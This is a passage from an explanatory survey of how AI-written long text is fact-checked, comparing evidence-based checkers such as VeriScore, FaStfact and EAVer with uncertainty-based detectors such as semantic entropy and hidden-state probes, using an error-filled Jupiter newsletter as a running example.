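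In the newsletter, the sentence about Galileo should go directly to the verifier. The book recommendation would probably never reach the verifier, because the first filter removes imperative sentences such as "try *The Banded Giant*".

Wang, Du and colleagues tested the method on 5,020 sentences from 380 long responses, and on two smaller scientific sets. With GPT-4o-mini doing the work on the main set, it used far fewer resources than the older methods:

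| Per response | SAFE | VeriScore | ElementCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims or sentences checked | 94.0 | 33.6 | 17.5 |
| Model calls | 125.0 | 45.3 | 26.0 |
| Searches | 94.0 | 33.6 | 21.3 |

ElementCheck was at least about as accurate as VeriScore. In deciding whether a sentence was supported, ElementCheck had a balanced accuracy of 73.8% and VeriScore 74.4% on 2,468 sentences that both methods covered, a difference small enough to be chance. When the methods also had to separate refuted sentences from those with too little evidence, ElementCheck scored 57.1% and VeriScore 51.8%.

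The graph seems to contribute little accuracy. With the graph switched off, adding the second search raised the share of unsupported sentences caught from 16% to 52%. When Wang, Du and colleagues instead picked the same number of sentences at random for closer checking, balanced accuracy was within a point of the graph's. The graph mainly saves money, by cutting the share of sentences that need a second search from 59% to 21%. A claim-based checker that searches again when its first results are inconclusive may therefore gain much of ElementCheck's advantage.

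A checker can also skip the list of claims and describe each error in free text. Peisakhovsky and colleagues tested models that did this for summaries. For the newsletter, a description might read "Jupiter is almost twice as dense as Saturn". The teacher can see what to change, and nobody has to decide where the claim begins and ends. But a list of errors doesn't show what the checker examined and found correct. If the list doesn't mention *The Banded Giant*, the teacher can't tell whether the checker found the book or never looked for it.

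## Finding evidence and reaching a verdict

Once a checker has a list of claims, it has to find evidence for each one and decide whether the two agree. Finding the evidence is often the harder part. Boonsanong and colleagues traced 30 wrong verdicts from their web-based checker, which ran on GPT-3.5, to the step that caused them. Poor evidence caused 16, a badly written claim caused 8, and misjudging adequate evidence caused 6. A newer model would probably make fewer misjudgements, but it still couldn't use a page that the search missed.

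### The density claim from query to verdict

The simplest way to check the newsletter's claim that Jupiter is less dense than Saturn is to search for the claim itself, as VeriScore does with Google. A query that contains the error may turn up pages that contain it too, so a neutral one such as "density of Jupiter and Saturn" is safer. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) search only for the name of the article's subject, so that the text they are checking can't influence the evidence. This suits encyclopaedia articles, but a search for "Jupiter" may not return Saturn's density. SAFE writes each query using the results of the earlier ones, so if one search returns only Jupiter's density, the next can be for Saturn's.

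The search engine returns a ranked list, often of ten results, each with a title, a link and a short extract. Some checkers read only the extracts, while others open the pages and select relevant passages by matching words or using an embedding model. An embedding model represents texts as lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar, so it can connect "less dense" with "lower mass per unit of volume" even though they share almost no words. When Boonsanong and colleagues replaced word matching with an embedding model, their checker's F1 on ChatGPT's text rose from 0.46 to 0.84. Their checker also keeps the sentences around each match, which would help identify the planet a figure describes.

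Finally, a language model reads the claim with the selected passages and returns a label, often with a reason. Good passages don't guarantee a correct verdict. In the planet example, a model given the density of each planet should refute the claim, but FacTool had both figures and still approved it.

### Sources of evidence

| Evidence | What the checker reads | The density claim | *The Banded Giant* (invented) |
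|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed copy of Wikipedia | Passages from one encyclopaedia on one date | Should refute it | Finds nothing, as with many real books |
| Search extracts | A sentence or so from each result | Refutes it if the extracts include both densities | Finds nothing, or a book with a similar title |
| Full web pages | Passages selected from each page | Should refute it | Finds nothing, or a book with a similar title |
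| The response's own citations | Pages the chatbot linked to | Skips it, as the newsletter has no link | Skips it, as the newsletter has no link |

A fixed copy of Wikipedia gives repeatable results and is free to search, but it leaves out many subjects. Saeed and Razniewski had GPT-5-mini write about a million encyclopaedia articles from memory, taking new subjects from the links in earlier articles. Wikipedia covered only 56.7% of the subjects. For the rest, they searched 133 selected websites, including other encyclopaedias, government sites and academic publishers.

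Search extracts cover the whole web but are very short. Wan and colleagues found that they averaged 24 words, while the full pages averaged about 7,000. One of their examples is the claim that the global smartphone market grew 27% annually from 2010 to 2015. VeriScore's extracts contained scattered growth figures, mostly for other years, and its verdict was "not enough evidence". Wan and colleagues' system, FaStfact, opened the pages and found a table of yearly sales, which rose from 296.65 million phones in 2010 to 1,423.90 million in 2015. It refuted the claim because growth had varied from 59% to 14% a year. The average annual rate gives a better reason:

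$$\left(\frac{1423.90}{296.65}\right)^{1/5} - 1 \approx 37\%$$

More text doesn't always help, however. The developers of ElementCheck, Wang and colleagues, varied the evidence that GPT-4o-mini received for each sentence and measured balanced accuracy:

| Evidence | One search | With a second search for unresolved parts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 extracts | 55.3% | 70.5% |
| 20 extracts | 53.9% | 67.0% |
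| Passages from 5 full pages | 51.1% | 65.6% |

Extra reading lowered accuracy with or without the second search. The longer evidence probably contained more irrelevant material, which a stronger model might handle better than GPT-4o-mini did.

### Unsupported and false

A claim that a search doesn't support may still be true, as with claims FEVER labels NotEnoughInfo. *OpenFC*, a fact-checking agent that Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained to search the web and open pages, uses FEVER's three verdicts and adds "conflicting evidence" for cases where credible, relevant sources disagree and nothing resolves the disagreement. A three-label scheme usually puts these cases under "not enough information", and a two-label scheme calls everything except "supported" unsupported. With two labels, the density claim and *The Banded Giant* would get the same flag, although the teacher should correct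 the density and look for the book. FaStfact's verifier distinguishes refuted claims from those with conflicting or insufficient evidence, but its final score counts them all as "non-supported".

The choice of labels can change the picture completely. On subjects that Wikipedia covers, Saeed and Razniewski found that it supported 68.4% of GPT-5-mini's claims, refuted 1.2% and left 30.5% unresolved. If n_s, n_r and n_u are the numbers of supported, refuted and unresolved claims, they define two scores:

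$$\text{True rate} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_r + n_u}, \qquad \text{Precision} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_r}$$

The true rate is 68.4%, but applying the precision formula to these averages gives about 98%. These figures don't justify concluding either that almost a third of the claims are wrong or that almost none are. Some of the unresolved claims are presumably false, but the evidence can't show how many. The method may also overcount unresolved claims, because the checker reads only the subject's own Wikipedia article and the relevant fact may be on another page.

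Even a "refuted" label can be wrong. A person reviewed 99 of the Wikipedia verdicts, 33 with each label, and judged only 24 of the claims to be refuted.

An empty search is also stronger evidence against some claims than others, but the label "not enough information" doesn't distinguish between them. A library catalogue should list a book published in 2018, so finding no trace of *The Banded Giant* is good evidence that it doesn't exist. Finding no record of how many people attended a village fair is much weaker evidence against a claimed attendance figure.

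### VeriFastScore: one pass over the response

Checking every claim separately is slow. For a typical response of 14 sentences and 23 claims, VeriScore needs about 60 model calls and searches and takes around 100 seconds, according to *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025). The paper's faster checker sends each sentence unchanged to Google and pools the extracts. A small trained model then reads the response and all the evidence together and lists the claims, labelling each "supported" or "unsupported".

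Rajendhran and colleagues report that VeriFastScore is 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore. However, their average times for each stage add up to 104 seconds for VeriScore and 23 for VeriFastScore, which implies a factor of about 4.5.

VeriFastScore's and VeriScore's scores for individual responses have a correlation of 0.80. VeriFastScore gave the same label to 66% of VeriScore's claims and the opposite label to 18%, and missed 15%. But VeriFastScore was trained on VeriScore's verdicts, and these figures measure its agreement with those verdicts, so they don't show how often either checker is right. Searching with unedited sentences is also a weakness, because a sentence like "Galileo saw four of its moons in 1610" would go to Google without the name of the planet.

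### FaStfact: searching only when unsure

FaStfact avoids some searches by relying on the model's memory for easy claims. As the model extracts each claim, it also gives a provisional verdict, which may be definite ("supported", "non-supported" or "irrelevant") or tentative ("likely supported", "likely non-supported" or "unsure"). FaStfact accepts a definite verdict without a search if the model gave that label a probability above a set threshold. It looks up the remaining claims on the web and reads the full pages. For the newsletter, the model would probably label the claim about Galileo's discovery "supported" from memory, but FaStfact should have to search for the book by P. Quillmere.

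Wan and colleagues measured how many tokens, the word fragments that models process, each method used. FaStfact used about 5,600 per response, compared with 22,800 for VeriScore and 49,600 for SAFE. On their benchmark of 400 responses, FaStfact's average factuality score was also the closest to the score based on human labels, with a gap of 0.012, compared with 0.107 for VeriScore. However, the annotators made those labels by correcting FaStfact's own claims and verdicts, which gives it an advantage.

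FaStfact did worse in the ElementCheck comparison, which used sentences from the same benchmark. With GPT-4o-mini, its balanced accuracy was 65.1%, against 74.4% for VeriScore with the same model. Wang and colleagues attribute both FaStfact's lower cost and its weaker verdicts to its reliance on the model's memory. The savings may therefore be worthwhile only with a model that stores more facts and better detects when its memory is insufficient.

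### EAVer: one search for related claims

EAVer, from September 2026, also searches only when unsure, but it checks related claims together. Checkers that look up each claim separately often retrieve the same pages many times. EAVer groups claims by subject and rates its confidence in each claim as high, medium or low. If its confidence is high for the whole group, it gives verdicts from memory. Otherwise, it runs a focused search for the group and writes a short summary of the results, which it can reuse for later claims.

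*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained small open models to do all this with 1,447 worked examples. Claude Opus 4.8 was given the correct labels and wrote the examples using live searches. The table gives the paper's results on the human-labelled claims from FaStfact's benchmark. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims, and FIRE is an older checker that keeps searching until it can decide on a claim.

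| Checker | Searches per response | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | None | 54.3% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | None | 72.2% | 42.1% |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 62.1% | 65.6% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 60.9% | 50.3% |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 69.3% | 48.1% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 65.0% | 36.3% |
| EAVer, trained from Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 74.1% | 35.9% |

(The search counts are averages over this test and a second one.)

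The model behind EAVer accepted nearly every claim before training. Training made it the best checker in the comparison, and it needed about a fifth as many searches as VeriFastScore. But EAVer still accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims, and its Macro-F1 was less than 2 points above that of Claude Opus 4.8 working from memory. Its main advantage over the larger model is that it is small enough to run cheaply.

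The second test is less informative because its labels came from VeriScore. When Zheng and colleagues ran VeriScore with GPT-4.1 on this test, it reached a Macro-F1 of only 63.4% against those labels. Different models and search results may explain much of the disagreement, but labels are a weak standard if the same method can't reproduce them.

Grouping and selective searching both seem to improve accuracy as well as reduce the number of searches. On the human-labelled test, EAVer averaged 4.1 searches per response. Without grouping, the average rose to 6.4 and Macro-F1 fell to 71.8%. Without the confidence rule, EAVer averaged 7.7 searches and its Macro-F1 was 72.2%.

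However, EAVer's confidence is only a rough guide to accuracy. On the second test, its verdicts were correct for 85% of high-confidence claims, 67% of medium-confidence claims and 80% of low-confidence claims. Zheng and colleagues suggest that medium-confidence claims seem familiar and lead to broad searches. A search for "Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922", for example, may return pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922, which are easy to confuse. Claims with rare names or technical terms lead to narrower searches and better evidence.

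### Checking a report against its citations

Many chatbots can now write long research reports with links to their sources. One way to check these reports is to open each link and see whether the page supports the sentence that cites it. This is evidence entailment again, but the chatbot has chosen the evidence. In *DeepResearchEval* (January 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues point out that this check fails when a report has no citations, skips any claim without one, and tests whether the source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. If the newsletter had linked its density claim to a blog post that made the same mistake, the claim would have passed.

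Verifiers can disagree even on the narrower question of whether the evidence supports a claim. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) examined 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers, which generates answers from Reddit users' comments. The small verifier MiniCheck found no support in the comments for 28.8% of the claims, while a large language model found none for 11.0%. Only 8.7% of the claims were unsupported according to both. None of these figures is an error rate, because a comment can support a claim and still be wrong.

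DeepResearchEval instead uses *active fact-checking*, which looks for new evidence whether or not a claim has a citation. The program splits a report into parts and extracts statements about details such as numbers, events, dates and people. An agent running on GPT-5-mini then searches the web, using the surrounding passage as context, and labels each statement Right, Wrong or Unknown.

Wang and colleagues applied this to 900 reports that nine commercial research tools wrote in 2025. The reports averaged 56 checked statements, of which about 8% were Wrong and 21% Unknown. Every tool had more Unknown statements than Wrong ones. The share labelled Right ranged from 58.9% for Perplexity to 82.3% for Manus, but a low share may partly reflect claims that are hard to look up.

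Four experts labelled 80 statements and agreed with the agent on 73%, with Wrong and Unknown counted as one label. In a second review of 20 disagreements, an expert working with GPT-5.2 sided with the agent on 70%. In one of these, a report gave the computing time used to train the DeepSeek-V3 model as "2,788M" hours instead of 2.788 million, a thousandfold error that the original annotator had missed. Using GPT-5.2 may have biased the review in the agent's favour, since the agent also relies on OpenAI models.

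The agent can also be too strict. One report priced basic medical triage software at $50,000 to $200,000. The agent found a page with that exact range but still chose Unknown because no official source established the figure. Another report stated that the Chinese company SMIC had made 7-nanometre chips without the most advanced equipment and had moved on to mass production at 5 nanometres. The agent confirmed the 7-nanometre chips but found no reliable confirmation of the 5-nanometre production. It labelled the whole statement Wrong, although its instructions call for Unknown when part of a statement is correct and the rest is unverifiable. A checker with a third label can therefore still confuse "unsupported" with "false".

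Active checking can also require the agent to take up to 30 turns of searching and reading, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this much work limits large-scale or real-time use.

### When the evidence misleads

Old pages are a common problem, as with the NASA page that gives Jupiter 79 moons. OpenFC ignores pages published after the claim and pages with no date. This is fair to old claims, because a 2020 statement that Jupiter has 79 known moons should pass. It doesn't help with new claims, because the NASA page is still allowed as evidence. DeepResearchEval gives its agent the current date, which may help it recognise outdated pages, but doesn't require it to prefer newer ones.

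Sources can also conflict. Rajendhran and colleagues found that a search sometimes returned passages for and against the same claim, which could flip VeriFastScore's label. OpenFC has a "conflicting evidence" label for such cases, but its average accuracy on six sets of supplied claims was 70.4%. Boonsanong and colleagues' checker instead reports the share of the evidence that supports a claim.

That share can mislead if several pages repeat the same mistake, because each page counts equally. *CoVer* (2026) adds a second check for claims that first appear to be supported. It rejects evidence that only quotes the claim or a rumour, or that concerns a different person or time. The headline "Is Jupiter less dense than Saturn?" would therefore not count as support, but a page that copied the error and stated it as fact might still pass. If the support fails this check, CoVer labels the claim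 "refuted", even when no evidence contradicts it. Saeed and Razniewski reduce the problem of repeated mistakes by searching only selected sites and blocking copies of Wikipedia, but a shorter list of sites leaves more claims without evidence.

Some claims, such as the freelancer's statement about their own skills, have no public evidence. For others, the evidence is behind a paywall or on a site that blocks automated readers. Retrieving more pages can help when one site is blocked, as Boonsanong and colleagues suggest, though it uses more resources. Otherwise, a checker can at best report that it found nothing and leave the decision to the user.

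A verifier can also find the right page but rely on its memory instead, as models seemed to do when Peisakhovsky and colleagues tested them on summaries. Zheng and colleagues tried to correct the verdict step. They collected 794 cases in which EAVer had found enough evidence but given at least one wrong verdict, changed only the verdicts, and trained the model to prefer the corrected versions. The cases included similar numbers of wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims, so the model couldn't improve just by flagging more. After training, all three models they tried accepted a smaller share of unsupported claims. The largest drop was from 38.5% to 34.2%, so that model still accepted about a third.

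## Detecting errors from the model's own uncertainty

FaStfact and EAVer skip the search when the model seems confident in a claim. Internal-signal detectors treat the model's uncertainty about what it wrote as a sign of error, usually without searching. This makes them useful for claims on which a search finds nothing, but each needs some access to the model. Some need only several responses to the same request, which anyone can get from a chatbot. Others need the probability of each word, which fewer services reveal, or hidden states (the numbers a model computes as it processes text), which are normally available only to someone running the model.

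### Comparing several answers

SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, has the model respond to the same request again, with some randomness in its choice of words, and checks whether the new responses agree with the original. A model that has learned a fact should repeat it, while invented details tend to change. If s is a statement from the original response and y₁ to y_m are the new ones, a simple version of the score is

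$$c(s) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \text{support}(y_j, s)$$

where support is 1 if the new response supports the statement and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the teacher requests the Jupiter piece ten more times. If nine of the new pieces say that Galileo saw four of Jupiter's moons in 1610, that claim scores 0.9. If none of them recommends *The Banded Giant*, the book scores 0. A real book could also score 0, though, because each new piece might recommend a different one.

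*Semantic entropy* groups answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread. If p_k is the share of answers in group k, then

$$SE = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Suppose a model answers "When did Galileo first see Jupiter's moons?" ten times. "1610" and "It was in 1610" belong to the same group, since each implies the other. If nine answers give 1610 and one gives 1609, the entropy is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.33. If ten answers about who wrote *The Banded Giant* split four, three, two and one among four authors, the entropy is 1.28. But if all ten answers wrongly state that Jupiter is less dense than Saturn, the entropy is 0, just as it would be for a well-known fact.

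This calculation suits short answers, which are also easier to label because there is usually one fact to check. Two articles about Jupiter almost never have the same meaning, so each would probably form its own group, and the entropy would be high even if both were accurate. A single score for the article also couldn't show which sentence was wrong. SelfCheckGPT adapts more easily to long text because it can score each statement separately.

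### Token probabilities

A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token, then choosing one. *Perplexity* summarises how unlikely the chosen tokens were:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(y_i)\right)$$

Here p(y_i) is the probability the model assigned to the i-th token given the earlier ones. *Token entropy* measures how evenly the model spread its probability over all the candidate tokens. Both take little compute because they need no extra responses, but the service has to provide the probabilities. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026), a study of uncertainty in long responses, reports such scores for five open models but not for GPT-4o.

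When a model answers a question with "1610", most of its uncertainty is about the year. In a full sentence, its probability is also split between words such as "saw", "spotted" and "observed", so each gets a lower probability even if the model gives the correct year a high one. In an example from Su and colleagues, a model correctly answered that Foo Fighters formed before Awolnation, then added a sentence about the band's history. Detectors based on internal signals flagged the answer because the wording was uncertain.

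*Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether token probabilities could separate true and false claims in long text. Llama-3-8B answered 200 LongFact prompts, split its answers into claims and labelled each claim using Google results. The test compared the 223 false claims with an equal number of the 2,394 true ones. Average token probability was not reliably better than guessing, whether taken over all tokens, the least certain tokens, or only those in names and other entities.

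Other studies have found a weak but useful signal. Obeso and colleagues scored names, dates and citations where they appeared in long answers, and perplexity reached an AUROC of 0.76 with Llama-3.1-8B. Differences in the labels may explain part of the disagreement, since Qin and colleagues used a small model to judge the evidence. In Fan and colleagues' biography tests, perplexity averaged 0.62 across the five open models, while counting how many new responses support a claim averaged 0.85.

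### Scoring a long response claim by claim

Bouchard and colleagues compared several ways to adapt repeated sampling to long text. Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, wrote 500 biographies each and answered 400 requests for facts about science and geography. A language model split each response into claims and graded them against Wikipedia.

The simplest method compares each claim with ten new responses to the same request. A small model estimates the probability that each response supports the claim, and the detector averages the ten probabilities. The graph method also splits the new responses into claims, then links every claim to the responses that support it. A claim scores highly if it is central to this graph. The question method, which includes a long-text version of semantic entropy, turns each claim into a question, has the model answer it six times, and measures how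 well the answers agree.

The call counts in the table are for a response with 25 claims, about the average in the study. Each AUROC range covers the five models, with the best version of the method chosen for each model.

| Method | Extra model calls | AUROC, biographies | AUROC, science and geography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the claim with new responses | 11 | 72–79% | 67–72% |
| Graph of claims and responses | 31 | 73–80% | 66–72% |
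| Turn the claim into a question | 176 | 62–65% | 56–59% |

The simplest method therefore performed about as well as the graph method and much better than the question method, with a fraction of the computation. Five new responses worked almost as well as ten. The method worked best when it measured support rather than just the absence of contradiction, even though measuring support penalises true details that the other responses leave out.

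A weakness of the question method is that small claims are often hard to turn into good questions. Bouchard and colleagues give the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor". The obvious question, "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", has several correct answers because she is also a comedian and a writer, so the answers can disagree without any of them being wrong. Naming the profession in the question would reveal the answer.

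A detector can also use the scores to edit a response by removing the least certain claims and having a model rewrite the rest. For Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, removing the lower-scoring half of the claims raised the share that were correct from 72% to about 90%. Of every 50 claims removed, about 23 were false and 27 were true. A teacher might prefer to see the uncertain claims marked and decide which to cut.

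The scores are better for ranking claims than for estimating the chance that one is true. Most were at best moderately calibrated, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of such claims are correct. The science and geography topics were those with the longest Wikipedia articles in each category, and Bouchard and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to obscure subjects, where errors are more likely.

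### Probes on hidden states

A *probe* is a small classifier that looks for signs of error in a model's hidden states. It learns from examples that people or another model have labelled as right or wrong. A linear probe calculates

$$p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h}_i + b)$$

where h_i is the hidden state at token i, the weights w and the constant b come from training, and σ converts the result to a probability. A probe can run while the model writes and adds very little computation. But it needs access to the hidden states and suitable training data. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, in *Do Androids Know They’re Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, found that their probes transferred poorly from one task to another, and from errors that people had inserted to those that models made naturally.

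Most early work on probes used short questions because correct answers to them are easy to label. Obeso and colleagues instead trained probes to find invented names, dates and citations in long text. These errors have clear boundaries, so each token can be given a label. This is harder with extracted claims, which may no longer match the words in the response. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web and labelled each entity, and the researchers trained the probes on about 25,000 long and short responses. For the stronger version, the LoRA probe, they also trained a small set of extra weights inside the model.

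The table gives the results for Llama-3.3-70B. The last column shows how many invented entities each detector catches in LongFact answers when it also flags 10% of the genuine ones.

| Detector | AUROC, short questions | AUROC, LongFact | AUROC, medical answers | Errors caught, LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 81% | 71% | 64% | 30% |
| Token entropy | 84% | 71% | 65% | 30% |
| Semantic entropy | 81% | 71% | 60% | 39% |
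| Linear probe | 95% | 87% | 87% | 65% |
| LoRA probe | 98% | 90% | 91% | 72% |

The probes lost much less accuracy on long text than the other detectors. None of their training examples came from the medical test, so they had learned more than the style of LongFact answers. But with Llama-3.1-8B, linear probes trained only on short answers had an AUROC about 10 points lower on long text than probes trained on long text. On short answers, probes trained on long text were less than 5 points below those trained on short answers.

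An AUROC of 90% can still mean many false alarms. Suppose a response contains 100 names and dates, of which 10 are invented. At the setting in the table, the LoRA probe would catch about 7 of the 10 and wrongly flag 9 of the other 90, so more than half its flags would be mistakes. Obeso and colleagues consider their probes too unreliable for deployment. They also tested a system that stops and declines to answer when the probe's score is too high, and found that reducing errors meaningfully meant losing about half the correct answers.

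Errors in the labels limit how well the probe can be trained and how accurately it can be scored. When Obeso and colleagues inserted 904 errors into passages from Wikipedia, their labelling method caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. They also labelled an entity as invented when the search found too little information about it, so the probe may learn to flag real but obscure people and books.

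These probes should catch invented entities, such as *The Banded Giant* and its author in the newsletter. They may miss "Jupiter is less dense than Saturn", because both planets are real and the mistake is in the comparison. But the probes also found many wrong solutions to maths problems, so they may detect more than invented entities.

A teacher using a commercial chatbot can't read its hidden states, but could run the finished text through an open model that has a probe. When Obeso and colleagues tested probes on text from other models, the AUROC was usually only 2 to 4 points lower than on text from the probe's own model. Probes on larger models did better, possibly because those models encode more facts.

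### Fact-checking without retrieval

A detector that works on another model's text uses one model's memory to check what another wrote, rather than measuring the author's uncertainty. In March 2026, *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* tested this by giving detectors only a claim, without the request or the rest of the response. It compared 18 methods on nine data sets, using three small models: Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Phi-4-mini. The study left out repeated sampling, which needs the original request.

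The paper also introduces INTRA, a probe that estimates the probability that a claim is true from each of the model's middle layers, then combines the estimates. Within each layer, it weights the tokens by how informative they seem. Among the methods that used the three small models without a search, INTRA had the highest average AUROC, at 73.3%. Asking the model for a verdict, much as in FacTool's self-checks, averaged 72.0%, and asking it for one after giving it five search extracts averaged 77.5%.

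The averages include simple template sentences such as "The city of Zürich is in Switzerland", on which several methods scored nearly 100%. Two of the data sets contain claims from long responses, one about popular subjects and the other about subjects that Wikipedia doesn't cover. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.1 on those claims and on claims made from short answers. Most of the trained detectors, including INTRA and the single-layer probe, learned from similar short-answer claims.

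| Signal | Short answers | Long text, popular subjects | Long text, obscure subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole claim | 78.2% | 69.9% | 70.0% |
| Perplexity | 73.3% | 62.4% | 59.3% |
| Asking the model | 72.8% | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Probe on one layer (SAPLMA) | 88.6% | 63.5% | 67.6% |
| Probe on several layers (INTRA) | 89.3% | 66.4% | 73.5% |
| Detector trained on long text (UHead) | 65.7% | 71.2% | 74.2% |
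| Asking the model, with search extracts | 72.8% | 72.7% | 71.0% |

The probes trained on short answers lost most of their advantage on long text, while UHead, which was trained on long text, did well on long text and poorly on short answers. This agrees with Obeso and colleagues' finding that training on short answers is not enough. Asking the model gave the most consistent results for Llama, but not for Ministral. With Ministral, the probability of the whole claim beat both INTRA and asking the model on both long-text sets. Its scores were 68.8% and 72.2%, compared with 67.0% and 64.0% for asking the model.

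The search extracts didn't help Llama on claims from long text. This is weak evidence against searching, because the method used only five short extracts and a small model to read them. GPT-4.1, a larger model working from memory, did much better, scoring 87.0% on popular subjects and 81.8% on obscure ones. The test was also easier than checking a raw response, because a language model had removed claims that were unclear without context. This filter removed 55% of the claims about popular subjects.

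Qin and colleagues also found that training helps most when the test resembles the training data. They measured balanced accuracy on claims from Llama-3-8B's long answers:

| Method | LongFact | Biographies | Biographies, trained on LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the claim is true | 69.9% | 72.3% | – |
| Ask for a probability | 53.4% | 56.3% | – |
| SelfCheckGPT, 20 new responses | 69.1% | 71.9% | – |
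| Probe | 74.4% | 77.0% | 71.1% |
| Fine-tune the model to judge claims | 76.1% | 78.2% | 74.7% |

When trained only on LongFact, the probe did slightly worse on biographies than asking the untrained model. Asking the model for a probability worked badly because it tended to give high numbers to false claims. Having it reason before answering "true" or "false" raised accuracy on LongFact from 69.9% to 74.9%. Qin and colleagues' own method, which adds explanations and related questions to the fine-tuning, reached 79.6% on LongFact and 80.9% on biographies.

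### UniFact: internal signals and evidence on the same answers

Internal-signal detectors are hard to compare with evidence-based checkers because their test sets usually differ. A fixed list of claims lacks the hidden states or repeated answers that internal-signal detectors examine. Su and colleagues addressed this in December 2025 with UniFact, a test framework that has a model answer questions during the test. The framework records the model's internal signals for the detectors and gives the text of its answers to the evidence-based checkers.

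The experiments used six sets of 500 questions with known answers. Some questions ask for a single fact, while others require the model to combine or compare facts. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B wrote the answers. A larger Qwen model labelled each answer as hallucinated or not by comparing it with the known answer and supporting passages. Human reviewers checked 1,602 of these labels and agreed with 97% of the "hallucinated" ones and 99% of the others.

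Thirteen detectors used internal signals, including token probabilities, probes and comparisons of repeated answers. Four evidence-based checkers searched a copy of Wikipedia and read the top three passages. They didn't see the passages used for labelling, so they could fail by finding the wrong evidence.

Detectors that use internal signals did best in seven of the 12 combinations of model and question set, and detectors that use evidence did best in the other five. No single internal-signal detector was best in every combination, and the scores of these detectors varied considerably between the two models. For example, the probe MIND had an AUROC of 80% for Llama on one question set but only 56% for Qwen on the same set.

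The two approaches also made different mistakes. When a detector was wrong, another of the same type was right about 50% of the time, while one of the other type was right 63% of the time. Judging from Su and colleagues' figures, the detectors in these mixed pairs were right roughly 66% of the time overall, so the errors of the two types were nearly unrelated. The evidence-based checkers often failed because they had found no useful passage. One rejected the correct answer that Taylor Momsen played Cindy Lou Who in the 2000 film about the Grinch, but accepted it when it had a relevant passage.

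Su and colleagues combined the approaches in two ways. The first averages the scores of an evidence-based checker and an internal-signal detector. The second searches for passages and accepts the verdict if they support or contradict the answer. If they do neither, it uses token entropy. The table shows the AUROC averaged over all 12 combinations, calculated from the published scores.

| Detector | Average AUROC |
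|---|---|
| Token entropy, the best internal signal | 68.8% |
| Small trained verifier with Wikipedia, the best use of evidence | 69.0% |
| Large model with Wikipedia | 65.1% |
| Average of the large model's score and token entropy | 71.6% |
| Pipeline: large model first, token entropy if unresolved | 75.8% |

The pipeline scored 7 points higher than the better of its two parts. Su and colleagues describe the gains as consistent, but the best combination beat every individual method in only 10 of the 12 cases, and on one set of Qwen's answers the pipeline was no better than guessing.

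UniFact's ranking of the individual detectors is less certain. In UniFact's tests, semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 53% on Llama's answers to trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset, but Obeso and colleagues measured 91% for the same model on questions from the same dataset. Implementation details can evidently matter a great deal, so UniFact's result is not good evidence that semantic entropy fails on short answers.

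UniFact also limits answers to 30 tokens, or about 20 words, roughly the length of one sentence in the newsletter. The checkers are given the question each answer addresses and don't have to extract claims. Both approaches would be harder to apply to a long response, where a search may start from an unclear claim and token entropy reflects many choices of wording. The pipeline's design should still be useful there, since some claims will lack evidence, but its 7-point gain may not hold for long responses.

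### When the model is consistently wrong

A model that has wrongly learned that Jupiter is less dense than Saturn may repeat the claim in every response and give it a high probability. A probe might detect something unusual in the hidden states, but there may be little to detect when the model has learned the falsehood as a fact.

A model can give a wrong answer with high certainty even when it is able to answer the question correctly. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) identified questions that a model consistently answered correctly, then changed the prompt without changing the question's meaning. Sometimes the model then gave a wrong answer with high certainty. All three models they tested made such errors, at estimated rates of 9% to 43%. These rates aren't estimates for ordinary chatbot responses, because the models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, the answers were short,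 and the prompts were designed to produce errors.

Bouchard and colleagues' editing experiment gives a rough estimate of how many errors in long text a model makes with confidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies contained 28 errors per 100 claims, and about 5 of those errors remained after the lower-scoring half of the claims was removed. Nearly a fifth of the errors therefore had higher confidence scores than the median claim. Newer models have more factual knowledge, but they can still be wrong without recognising it, as Claude Opus 4.8 often was when it judged claims from memory in the EAVer test.

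Consistency within a response can also hide an error. Fan and colleagues describe a biography in which the model gets a person's profession wrong and then invents a career to match. New versions of the biography tell much the same story, so comparing them suggests that the story is true. But when the researchers asked about the profession in a separate conversation, the model gave inconsistent answers. Their method therefore asks separate questions about each claim and combines the results with a comparison of whole responses. It also treats claims that follow a doubtful one as more suspect, since they may depend on it.

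Checking the model's own uncertainty can expose a story the model invented as it wrote, but not a falsehood it gives every time, whether the claim appears in a biography or on its own. Detecting those consistent errors requires outside evidence.

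## How far one detector works across tasks

Researchers have tested most internal-signal detectors on only a few kinds of text, usually answers to short questions. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 of them on 17 datasets under the same conditions. A detector's accuracy varied with the task and with the model that wrote the text.

### Sixteen detectors on seventeen datasets

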